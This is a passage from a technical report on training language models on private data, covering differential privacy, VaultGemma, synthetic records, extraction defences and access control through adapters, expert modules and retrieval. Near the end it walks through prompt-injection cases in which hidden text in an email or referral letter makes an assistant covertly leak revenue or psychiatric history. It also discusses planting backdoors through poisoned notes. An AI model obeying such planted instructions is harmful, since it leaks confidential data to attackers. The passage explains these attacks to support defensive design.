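An epsilon means little until the developer states what counts as one record. Suppose the hospital group protects each note at an epsilon of 1, and a patient has ten notes. Removing each note allows a factor of $e$, so the limit for the patient is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, ignoring delta. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a similar example, in which somebody repeats a secret in five emails, each with an epsilon of 3. The combined factor is over 3 million. More careful accounting can lower such figures, but they still grow quickly.

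The group can instead make the patient the protected unit. The software then picks patients at random, combines the gradients of each patient's notes, and clips the combined gradient. An epsilon of 1 then covers everything in a patient's own file, including a history that clinicians copied from note to note. The disadvantage is that a patient with 200 notes can influence each training step no more than a patient with one. If patients have ten notes on average, the number of protected units also falls from 5 million to 500,000, so the same amount of noise harms the model more.

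The rule for several records is also why differential privacy gives so little protection against poisoning. With note-level protection at an epsilon of 1, the guarantee limits the effect of 250 poisoned notes only to a factor of $e^{250}$, a number with 109 digits. Even at an epsilon of 0.05, the factor is about 270,000. The noise may still weaken a backdoor, but differential privacy doesn't guarantee this.

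The group could usefully limit one dishonest contractor's influence by making the contractor the protected unit. At an epsilon of 1, all of that contractor's notes together could make a backdoor at most 2.7 times as likely. But the same limit would apply to a contractor who typed 50,000 honest notes, so the group would waste much of its data. An attacker with many accounts would also get around the limit.

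### Private fine-tuning of a public model

Private training works much better when it starts from a model already trained on public data. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. A model trained privately from random weights, at an epsilon of 8, was right 39.2% of the time. Another team first trained a model on 4 billion web images without privacy protection, then fine-tuned it privately on ImageNet. The resulting model was right 86.8% of the time at an epsilon of 1, about as often as the best model trained on ImageNet alone without privacy.

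The base model has already learned general features without any added noise, such as grammar and common facts from text, or the look of edges, fur and wheels from images. The private stage only has to adjust these to the new task. That takes fewer steps, so each step can use more of the privacy budget and add less noise. Developers can also restrict private training to an adapter. Private training adds noise to every weight it trains, so training fewer weights means less noise in total.

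### VaultGemma

Google has tried protecting the pretraining stage as well. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DP-SGD from the first step. It was the largest openly downloadable model of its kind at the time. Its epsilon is at most 2 and its delta at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$.

The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and Google counted each copy as a separate unit. A short document with seven copies would have a combined epsilon of up to 14, which allows its presence to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 1.2 million. Most sources contributed fewer than three copies of any document, but a phone number that appears on dozens of web pages has hardly any formal protection.

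Private pretraining takes so much compute because it needs huge batches to keep the noise small relative to the gradient. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.614, which across a billion weights gives noise with a total length of about $0.614 \times \sqrt{10^9}$, or 19,400 times the clipping limit. Google divided this noise by a batch size of about 518,000 sequences, so the noise in the average was only about 4% as long as the longest possible average gradient. With a batch of 1,000, the noise would have been 19 times as long as that gradient. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because much of the noise falls on combinations of weights that barely affect the predictions.

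At that batch size, 100,000 steps came to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over a 13-trillion-token collection. Sinha and colleagues chose these settings with the help of *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and predicted the final loss to within 1%.

They compared the result with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size without this protection, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages:

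| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as nonprivate models from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 may have other causes, since VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2. To test for memorization, the researchers prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had reproduced some passages.

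### Factual errors

The low general knowledge score fits the finding of *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) that privately trained models make more false statements. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on science and AI written after GPT-J's pretraining data ended. The models then wrote articles from the titles alone, and another language model split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real article.

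| Model | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at an epsilon of 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at an epsilon of 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At an epsilon of 8, the model kept about a third of the improvement on science topics and none on AI topics. The differences are small, and the one on AI topics at an epsilon of 16 could be due to chance. Human checkers found the same general pattern. In the more accurate articles, they found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

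The test is partly unfair to private training, which is supposed to prevent a model from learning a fact that appears in only one record. However, the private models wrote something false in place of what they had failed to learn, instead of leaving it out. A hospital's model would rely less on memory when drafting a summary because it would be given the patient's notes, but it could still invent details where the notes were incomplete.

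Ramesh and colleagues also found that the private models often had a better average loss on a topic but were less accurate about it. If the hospital group judged a private model by its loss on held-out notes, it could miss the extra errors.

### Choosing public text with private data

Public text helps more when it resembles the private text, but the choice of public text may leak information if the owner uses private data to make it. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (Chen, Afonja and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that covers this choice with the differential privacy guarantee.

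They start by training a small model on each public collection separately. These models never see private data, so they cost no privacy. The software then looks for the weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ at which a blend of the small models best predicts the private text:

$$\min_{\lambda} \; \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i f_i(x),\, y\right)\right],$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the prediction of the $i$th small model, $y$ is the true next token and $L$ is the loss. It finds the weights with clipped and noisy gradients, as in DP-SGD. There are only as many weights as public collections, sixteen in the main language experiment, so the noise does little harm. Finally, the developer pretrains a new model on the collections in those proportions and fine-tunes it privately.

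Chen and colleagues split the private data into two parts, using one to choose the mixture and the other to fine-tune. Each person's data therefore affects only one stage, so the overall epsilon is the larger of the two stages' epsilons rather than their sum. The split leaves less data for fine-tuning. For this to work at a hospital, all of a patient's notes would have to be in the same part.

They tested the method on about 80,000 emails that 148 Enron employees had sent, with the employee as the protected unit. The public collections came from the Common Pile. Perplexity on unseen emails was as follows, and lower is better:

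| Public text | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of each collection | 19.9 | 19.2 | 18.2 |
| Privately chosen shares | 16.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |

The chosen mixture at an epsilon of 1 did better than equal shares at an epsilon of 5, even though 30% of the private data was used to choose it. The method also improved the diagnosis of chest X-rays. An audit in those tests showed that the choice of public data can itself leak information about the private data. The mixture weights leaked enough without noise to imply an epsilon of at least 5.6 in one case, but the audit never measured more than 0.131 once noise was added.

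These language models were small, at 355 million parameters, and the researchers privately trained only their last layers. The hospital group can't choose the pretraining data of a base model someone else has already trained. It might use the same approach to pick the general text for continued pretraining, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

### Objections to public pretraining

Private fine-tuning does not protect the people whose data is in the base model. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages at an epsilon of 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. The model then completes the phone number of a man who had once put it in a government report. The company can correctly tell him that it kept its promise, because the promise covered only the users' messages and his number came from the pretraining data. Tramèr and colleagues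 think he would be right to feel misled, and that such cases could make people distrust differential privacy even where organisations apply it properly, as in a census.

A model can do harm by revealing the number even if it was already public. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to doxxing, in which someone gathers a person's scattered public details and posts them where others can easily find them. One response is to protect the web text too, as VaultGemma does, but this makes the model much less capable. Another is to pretrain only on text that people have agreed to share for this purpose. The Common Pile doesn't meet that standard, because its curators checked copyright but not whether the people described in the text had consented.

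The second objection is that the evidence for public pretraining often comes from tests whose "private" data closely resembles the public data. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and then privately learn CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, all of which ImageNet contains. One model trained on web images scored 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without seeing any CIFAR-10 training pictures. This kept those pictures perfectly private, but the score tells us little about how well the approach would work on hospital data. On a medical image test called PCam, a similar model scored 59.6%, not much better than guessing between two answers.

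Later evidence from medicine is more encouraging. Tramèr and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Berrada and colleagues, who pretrained on general images and then fine-tuned privately on two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The results were close to the best achieved without privacy. However, Berrada and colleagues didn't train a private model from random weights for comparison, so it is unclear how much the public images contributed. Chen and colleagues did make that comparison and found that public pretraining helped, but their "public" data was CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which the earlier study had treated as private. Their result shows that records released by other hospitals are useful, which is a much weaker claim than that data from the open web is useful.

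The question is still open for clinical notes. If Marek and colleagues are right, similarity between the public and private data also increases leakage at the same epsilon.

Tramèr and colleagues also object that the best models are so large that they can force a choice about whose privacy to protect. A company could fine-tune a huge model with differential privacy, which protects the people in the training data, but its users would have to send their messages to a remote server. It could instead put a small model on each user's phone, but might have to give up differential privacy to make that model accurate enough. This objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2022 because small models have improved greatly, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper. It still applies to anyone who wants the most capable commercial models.

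### The lower bounds

El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a more fundamental argument, that no method could train a large model both privately and accurately. Training repeatedly averages gradients, so they look at the best possible error of a private average. If $N$ people each contribute a list of $d$ numbers with a length of at most $\Delta$, then for any private method there is some data on which the squared error is at least a constant times

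$$\frac{s(\varepsilon, \delta)\, d\, \Delta^2}{N^2 (\log 2d)^4},$$

where $s$ is a function that doesn't fall as the privacy becomes stricter. They expect $\Delta$ to grow like $\sqrt{d}$, which makes the error grow roughly like $d^2/N^2$. An accurate model would then need far more people than weights. The illustrative hospital has 7 billion weights and perhaps 500,000 patients, or 14,000 weights per patient, so on this argument its position is hopeless.

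The theorem applies to fine-tuning as well as pretraining, since both average gradients. But the pessimistic conclusion depends on further assumptions that fit fine-tuning poorly.

The most important one is that DP-SGD clips every gradient to a fixed length, so $\Delta$ doesn't grow with the number of weights. With $\Delta = 1$ in place of $\sqrt{d}$, the bound for the hospital falls by a factor of 7 billion. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out successful private fine-tuning, though this doesn't prove that it will succeed, because clipping introduces its own error. The theorem also concerns the worst possible data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that private learning is much easier when people's data is alike, and notes from one hospital, full of the same templates, are more alike than text from the whole web.

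A poor average also does less harm when training starts from a good model. The ImageNet results support this: leading private models did well even though they had over 250 million weights and only about 1.3 million training images. Much of what they had learned came from public images, but an owner who needs to protect only the fine-tuning data can use public data this way.

The argument is stronger against private pretraining on very mixed text. VaultGemma had about 13 sequences for every weight and still performed much worse than nonprivate models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would add that private fine-tuning leaves the base model's training data exposed, an objection Tramèr and colleagues also make.

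### Synthetic records

An owner can also use differential privacy to produce new text. The hospital group could fine-tune a model with differential privacy, have it write invented notes, and train other models on those. Because the guarantee covers anything computed from the private model, the group could read the notes first and use them repeatedly without increasing epsilon. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 that takes this approach. It also cites a 2024 method that has an existing model propose texts and uses the private data only to select among them, under differential privacy.

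Synthetic text without such a step has no guarantee, although it may leak little in practice. Zhao and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 5,000 computer-generated patient records and 100 canaries, each with an invented drug name. They put between 1 and 64 copies of each canary in the training data. In one version of the data, a language model had paraphrased every record. In another, it had also replaced any detail unusual enough to identify a patient. They then trained adapters on two models, with 4 billion and 20 billion parameters.

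Ordinary fine-tuning gave the most capable models, but they leaked heavily. Scrubbing names and addresses barely helped, because it left in details such as drug names, which aren't identifiers. DP-SGD at an epsilon of 8 kept leakage low even with 64 copies in the training data, a level of repetition at which the formal limit is meaningless, but the models learned much less about medical records. Rewriting the text to replace unusual details gave the best balance, with low leakage and only a small loss of ability.

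The comparison may overstate how much worse DP-SGD is. DP-SGD used batches of about 512 records, compared with 4 for the other methods. If it also made two passes over the data, as the paper's settings indicate, it updated the weights only about 29 times, while the others did so more than 3,600 times. So little training would limit both how much the model learned and how much it leaked.

Rewriting can introduce errors into medical records. In the paper's example, the rewriting model replaced the invented drug with imatinib, a real cancer drug, in the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay. This removed the canary, but a model trained on many such records could learn false associations between drugs and diseases. The rewriter that best protected privacy was GPT-5.5, a commercial model, so the group would have to send all of its notes to OpenAI to use it.

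### A guarantee against extraction alone

A weaker guarantee than differential privacy may preserve more of a model's usefulness. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, February 2026) presents a method meant to limit only how much text an attacker can extract. The method splits the private data in two and fine-tunes a separate model on each part. At every token, it combines the two models' predictions so that the result stays close to both. If a patient's record is in only one part, the other model was not trained on it and can't have memorised it.

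Suppose the next token is a digit of a patient's number. One model has memorised the digit and gives it a probability of 91%, while the other gives every digit 10%. The simplest way to combine them is to take the lower probability for each digit and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The memorised digit still ends up at 53%, because the first model's high probability for that digit leaves little for the others. To correct for this, Segal and colleagues first divide each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, which largely removes the effect and lowers the memorised digit's probability to 15%.

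At each step, they also replace most of each fine-tuned model's token scores with the base model's, keeping only the ten tokens whose differences matter most. This makes their theoretical limit on leakage much smaller without reducing next-token accuracy on unseen text.

| Measure | One unprotected model | Combined model | Model that never saw the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ten-digit IDs extracted, given a name | 73% | below 0.1% | almost none |
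| Tokens of mathematical abstracts recovered | 84% | 46% | 38% |
| Average exposure of planted strings | 28 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The experiments in the first two rows used 50 passes over the training data to encourage memorisation, so their unprotected figures are unusually high. The experiment with planted strings used only five passes. The second row shows that some leakage remains.

The guarantee assumes that at least one of the two fine-tuned models was not trained on the secret or an equivalent version of it. The hospital group would need to keep all of a patient's notes in the same part of the data, and a letter about a relative could still put the same fact in the other part. Each answer also takes three models' worth of computation, because the software runs the base model and both fine-tuned models. The protection applies only to the combined output, so a systems administrator who can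 read the weights could query either fine-tuned model directly and extract whatever it had memorised.

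## Separating private data by access rights

A cardiology nurse at the example hospital group needs a reason to open a psychiatric note. If the group trains one model on all its notes and gives every clinician a login, the nurse can ask the model about a colleague without opening any file. Differential privacy would limit what the model reveals from any single note, but it protects information less well when it is repeated across many records. A company's pay policy, for example, may appear in hundreds of documents that the same employees aren't allowed to read.

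### Why one shared model breaks access rules

Each document in a company's file system has an access list, which names the people and groups who may read it. The software checks this list before opening the document. Training uses the document's text but not its access list. It also adjusts the same weights for every department's documents, so the finished model has no record of who may see which information.

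*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), gives the example of Bob, who works outside the human resources department but can use a model trained on its files. He could learn the company's pay policies even if the model never repeats a sentence word for word, because a paraphrase reveals just as much. Software that scans the model's answers can recognise a card number, but it can't tell whether a reply to Bob drew on documents he isn't allowed to read.

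Under one strict proposed rule, a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its fine-tuning data. The rule treats training on a document as showing it to every user, so it works no matter how good an attacker is at extracting training data. It requires accurate access lists. If someone loses access to a document, they must also lose access to the model, or the owner must retrain it without that document.

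The rule forces a choice between training on more documents and serving more people. Suppose the hospital group has 1,000 clinicians. Of these, 400 may read only emergency notes, 250 may read emergency and cardiology notes, 150 only oncology notes, 100 only psychiatric notes, and 100 may read everything. Some of the models it could build are:

| Notes in the illustrative model | Number of notes | Clinicians who may use it | Notes × clinicians |
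|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 2 million | 750 | 1.5 billion |
| Emergency and cardiology | 3.5 million | 350 | 1.2 billion |
| Oncology | 1 million | 250 | 0.25 billion |
| Psychiatry | 0.5 million | 200 | 0.1 billion |
| All four departments | 5 million | 100 | 0.5 billion |

If an administrator has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the largest product in the last column. Finding it can take too long in a big organisation, so they use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, the software collects all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds to the list anyone else who may read them all. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, so the company has a commercial interest in the argument.

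In this example the method would pick the emergency model, which leaves out 60% of the notes and is of no use to 250 clinicians. The method would rarely pick a model for a small department such as psychiatry. Bhatt and colleagues mention that an owner could give some people or documents more weight. The group could also build several models.

### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review cited an unnamed US defence official as saying that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on classified networks had used secret documents to answer questions but had not been trained on them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of a company's model. The Pentagon would still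 own the data, and the company's staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon planned to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images.

These precautions mainly protect the data from outsiders. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* recounts a concern about insiders raised by Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. If the whole department used one model, people could get information from it that they weren't cleared to see.

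Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives an example in German (2026), *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from secret sources in Asia, but could ask such a model for those sources' real names. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond says. He has a commercial interest in this argument, because he now runs a company that prepares documents for retrieval, the alternative to training on them. But the experiments with planted details give his concern some support, because a name that recurs in many reports is easier to extract than one that appears once.

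Training a separate model for each classification level wouldn't solve this, since two analysts with the same clearance may have access to different compartments. Twenty compartments allow over a million combinations of access, though an agency would need models only for the combinations its staff hold.

Later announcements concern the use of models on classified networks, which doesn't require training on secret documents. In May 2026 eight companies agreed to deploy their models on Defense Department networks for classified and top secret data (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' after a contract dispute. ChatGPT Mil, a version for sensitive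 but unclassified work, will not use the department's data for training, according to Fortune (2026). These reports don't confirm that anyone has begun training on classified data.

### One adapter per permission group

The hospital group has only four departments, so there are $2^4 - 1 = 15$ possible combinations of access. It could keep one base model and train an adapter for each combination, or train one for each department and load the ones a clinician is allowed to use. *SEQR* (2025) describes a 2024 method, AdapterSwap, that divides data between adapters in this way to control access by user.

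The table below compares the work each design requires. It assumes adapters of the size described earlier, on four matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. The expert modules are larger add-ons.

| Illustrative design | Parts to train | Parts that use each note | Storage beyond the base model | Parts to retrain if a psychiatric note must go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for every combination | 15 | 8 | 0.5 GB | 8 |
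| Adapter for every department | 4 | 1 | 0.13 GB | 1 |
| Expert module for every department | 4 | 1 | about 34 GB | 1 |
| Retrieval | 0 | 0 | The search index | 0 |

Storing the adapters takes few resources, but training and maintaining them takes more. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which presents a rival method, argues that the resources needed for role-specific adapters grow with the number of roles. The group could limit this growth by building only the combinations that clinicians hold, of which there are five in the staffing example.

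Adapters trained on part of the archive will probably be less accurate. In the Apple experiments with Enron emails, doubling the amount of training text lowered the loss on the emails by about 3%, so an adapter trained on a quarter of the notes might have a loss about 6% higher than one trained on the whole archive. Clinical notes may behave differently, and psychiatry has much less than a quarter of them. Splitting the archive would also lose connections between departments. For example, some cancer drugs damage the heart, and an adapter trained only on cardiology notes may have learned little about those drugs. Loading the oncology adapter as well might help, but the two have never been trained to work together.

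Separation helps contain data poisoning. If a contractor plants a backdoor in cardiology notes, it can't affect someone whose adapter wasn't trained on those notes.

Adapters can't enforce access rules themselves, so the software that loads them must. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) presents LOCKET, a system in which a user's key determines which adapter the model uses. In tests on emails, court cases and business reviews, LOCKET leaked much less personal information when the key was missing or wrong, and performed about as well as an unprotected model when the key was right. Because the key controls only which adapter the model uses, a clinician with a valid psychiatry key could still extract one patient's details from the psychiatry adapter, as could an administrator who copied the adapter file.

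### Expert modules in FlexOlmo

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, let each data owner train a much larger module without sharing its data. Their model is a mixture of experts. In each layer of an ordinary language model, a feedforward network processes every token separately. A mixture of experts has several such networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k} \text{softmax}(r(x)_i)\, M_i(x), \qquad r(x) = W_r\,x.$$

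Here $x$ is the layer's input for one token and $M_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The router multiplies $x$ by the matrix $W_r$, which has one row per expert, to get a score for each expert. The layer then uses the $k$ highest-scoring experts and gives more weight to those with higher scores.

An owner starts with a model trained on public text and copies its feedforward networks. Training changes only the copy and that owner's row of $W_r$, while the public expert and the rest of the model stay fixed. Each copy trains alongside the same public expert, so the new experts learn to work with it and, indirectly, with each other. Training the copies without the public expert lowered the average test score from 46.7 to 38.8. After training, anyone can combine the experts by putting their rows together, or remove one by deleting its networks and its row.

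In the main comparison, the researchers combined public text with separate collections of mathematics, educational text and code:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| Best single-collection model (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Best earlier method of combining separate models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Trained on everything together, same computing, half the data | 46.3 |
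| Trained on everything together, twice the computing, all the data | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo achieved about three-quarters of the improvement that came from training on all the data together. It fell furthest short in coding, where it scored 17.3 against 27.0 for the model trained on all the data. Some of the difference may come from the extra computing rather than from separating the data. The paper also reports a 41% relative improvement over the public model, but the improvement calculated from these average scores is about 30%, and for a larger version with eight experts it is 24%.

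The hospital group shouldn't expect the same results, because each owner in the experiment trained for 50 billion tokens. A department with a quarter of the hospital's archive has 500 million tokens, a hundredth as much. The modules also take a lot of memory. Adding four would increase the group's model from 7 billion parameters to about 24 billion. *FlexMoRE* (2026) addresses this with smaller experts, which owners can train as adapters or make by compressing full-sized ones.

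Removing the news expert from the eight-expert version made it worse at writing news but hardly changed its other results. This removes an owner's data much more cleanly than is possible with shared weights. However, in an optional last stage, the owners pick public documents that resemble their private ones, and the developer uses these to adjust the router for all the experts. The choice of documents depends on the private data, so deleting an expert after this stage may leave a faint trace of its data in the rest of the router.

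Shi and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could extract an owner's documents. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and sampled ten continuations. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least a 90% match. The extraction rate was 1.6% for an ordinary model trained on that collection and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. It was 0.1% for a model not trained on the collection, apparently because some openings have only one likely continuation.

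They call this a small leak that some owners might accept, and advise owners of sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy. In an archive of 5 million notes, a rate of 0.7% would come to 35,000 notes. But mathematical text isn't much like clinical text. The test also counts only long near-copies, so it would miss a leak of just a patient's phone number.

Two later papers criticize the router. Each owner's row starts as the average of numerical summaries of its documents, and *MetaMoE* (2026) argues that sharing this average reveals information about the private data. FlexOlmo adjusts the row further during training, so other owners may not see the exact average. A single note barely changes an average over a million notes, but it could noticeably change the average for a small psychiatric unit. *DistMoE* (2026) reports that the scores from separately trained rows aren't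 comparable, which can lead the router to choose the wrong expert. The software must therefore remove the experts the clinician may not use before the router chooses, so that a wrong choice doesn't break an access rule, even if it makes the answer worse.

### Retrieval with a permission check

Retrieval can apply the group's access rules to each question by searching only the notes that the clinician asking it may read. If staff need a reason to open another department's notes, the software can ask for the reason, record it and release one patient's file. An adapter cannot limit access to one patient in this way, because it has already learned from every patient in the department.

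German describes how defence contractors use retrieval for the same purpose. The Iraq analyst's assistant can search a library of documents about Iraq, and neither the library nor the model's training data contains the secret reports on China. Many of these systems also delete the questions and answers at the end of a session.

Retrieval can also be less accurate than training on the private data. Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches a model a specialised field more effectively, and that each answer then takes less computation because the input can be shorter. A general model may misread a hospital's shorthand even when given the right note, and it can't use a note the search missed. None of the papers on adapters and experts discussed here compares those designs with retrieval on the same private documents, so the size of the loss in accuracy is unknown. It may be small for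 discharge summaries, since the model needs the patient's own notes in any case.

An assistant that checks only the access rights of the person asking can still leak private data to someone else. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that searches Alice's mailbox. Bob emails Alice to ask for a meeting date. Hidden text in his message, perhaps white letters on a white background, tells the assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds revenue of $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends the reply, which tells Bob the figure.

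An attacker could do the same to the hospital with a referral letter. Hidden text in the letter might tell the model to offer a morning appointment if the patient has ever stayed in a psychiatric ward and an afternoon one otherwise. A clinician who checked the reply would see nothing wrong. Filters for hidden instructions miss some of them, and a request for a patient's history may be legitimate when it comes from someone authorized to see it.

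Bhatt and colleagues would have the software check the permissions of everyone involved in the exchange. For a reply to Bob, it could use only documents that both Alice and Bob may read. It would need Alice's consent to use any other document, or would have to leave that document out if it sends messages automatically. The same condition applies to any fine-tuned model that helps write the reply. If Bob works outside the company, the software must use a general public model instead.

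The strict rule conflicts with the hospital group's main purpose, drafting discharge summaries. These usually go to a patient's family doctor, who isn't allowed to read the hospital's archive, so no model trained on the archive could draft them. The group could decide that a clinician's review makes the risk acceptable, but the clinician can't tell whether a phrase came from another patient's file. The problem mostly disappears if the group uses retrieval with a base model that wasn't trained on the archive, because the software then needs only the notes of the patient the letter is about.

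Retrieval also depends on accurate access lists. Lax permissions do more harm once an assistant can search every file a user is technically able to open. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot had found that the tool could let them read human resources documents and chief executives' emails.

Retrieval systems can also be poisoned. An attacker needed about 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in pretraining, but a single false note can mislead a retrieval system if the software retrieves it to answer a question. The damage is easier to undo, since deleting the note stops the software from using it again. Retrieval doesn't remove a backdoor already in the base model, and anyone who can add to the archive might be able to activate one by writing its trigger in a note that the software later retrieves.

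### Who holds the data during training

The hospital's internal access rules don't bind an outside company that trains or runs the model. If the hospital uses retrieval, it sends the company the passages retrieved for each question, but if the company trains the model, the hospital has to hand over the whole archive.

Businesses have become more cautious about even the smaller exposure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, relaying a September 2026 report by The Information, traces the concern to a June policy change that lets Anthropic retain data from customers who use its Fable model. Anthropic says it does this to check for misuse. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say that by default they don't train on data from customers with certain business contracts, but an intruder can steal retained text whether or not anyone trains on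 it.

Nvidia uses Fable only for tasks without sensitive data and runs the rest on its own system. The drug company Novo Nordisk still uses Anthropic's Claude but forbids staff to give it proprietary data. A large American utility cancelled a trial of Fable because Anthropic wouldn't irrevocably promise to retain none of its data. The telecoms company C Spire has contracts that rule out training on its data but let its two model suppliers collect technical information about how it uses their models. C Spire says neither supplier has clearly explained what this information includes.

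As a middle option, Microsoft offers to run models on isolated private cloud servers that send nothing to outside AI companies, but Tom's Hardware notes that this is expensive. The customer still has to trust Microsoft. Amazon's Nova Forge requires similar trust because the training happens on Amazon's machines, whereas Mistral's Forge can run in the customer's own data centre.

The defence company Northrop Grumman runs open models on air-gapped servers, which have no connection to outside networks. This is possible because the models' weights are openly available, so a user can train and run them without the developer's involvement. The Pentagon's agreements include Nvidia's open Nemotron models, which staff can inspect and modify for military uses, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The Pentagon could in principle train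 such a model on secret documents without giving the supplier's employees access to them.

The illustrative hospital group could probably afford to do its own training. Shi and colleagues pretrained their 7-billion-parameter public model on 1 trillion tokens in three days, using 512 Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, one server with eight of these chips could process the group's 20-billion-token run in about four days. Training a separate full model for each of the 15 combinations would take about a month in total, if the length of each run were proportional to the amount of notes it used. By training in-house, the group would avoid sending its archive to anyone, but its own staff would have to secure the server, the intermediate copies of the model and the finished weights.
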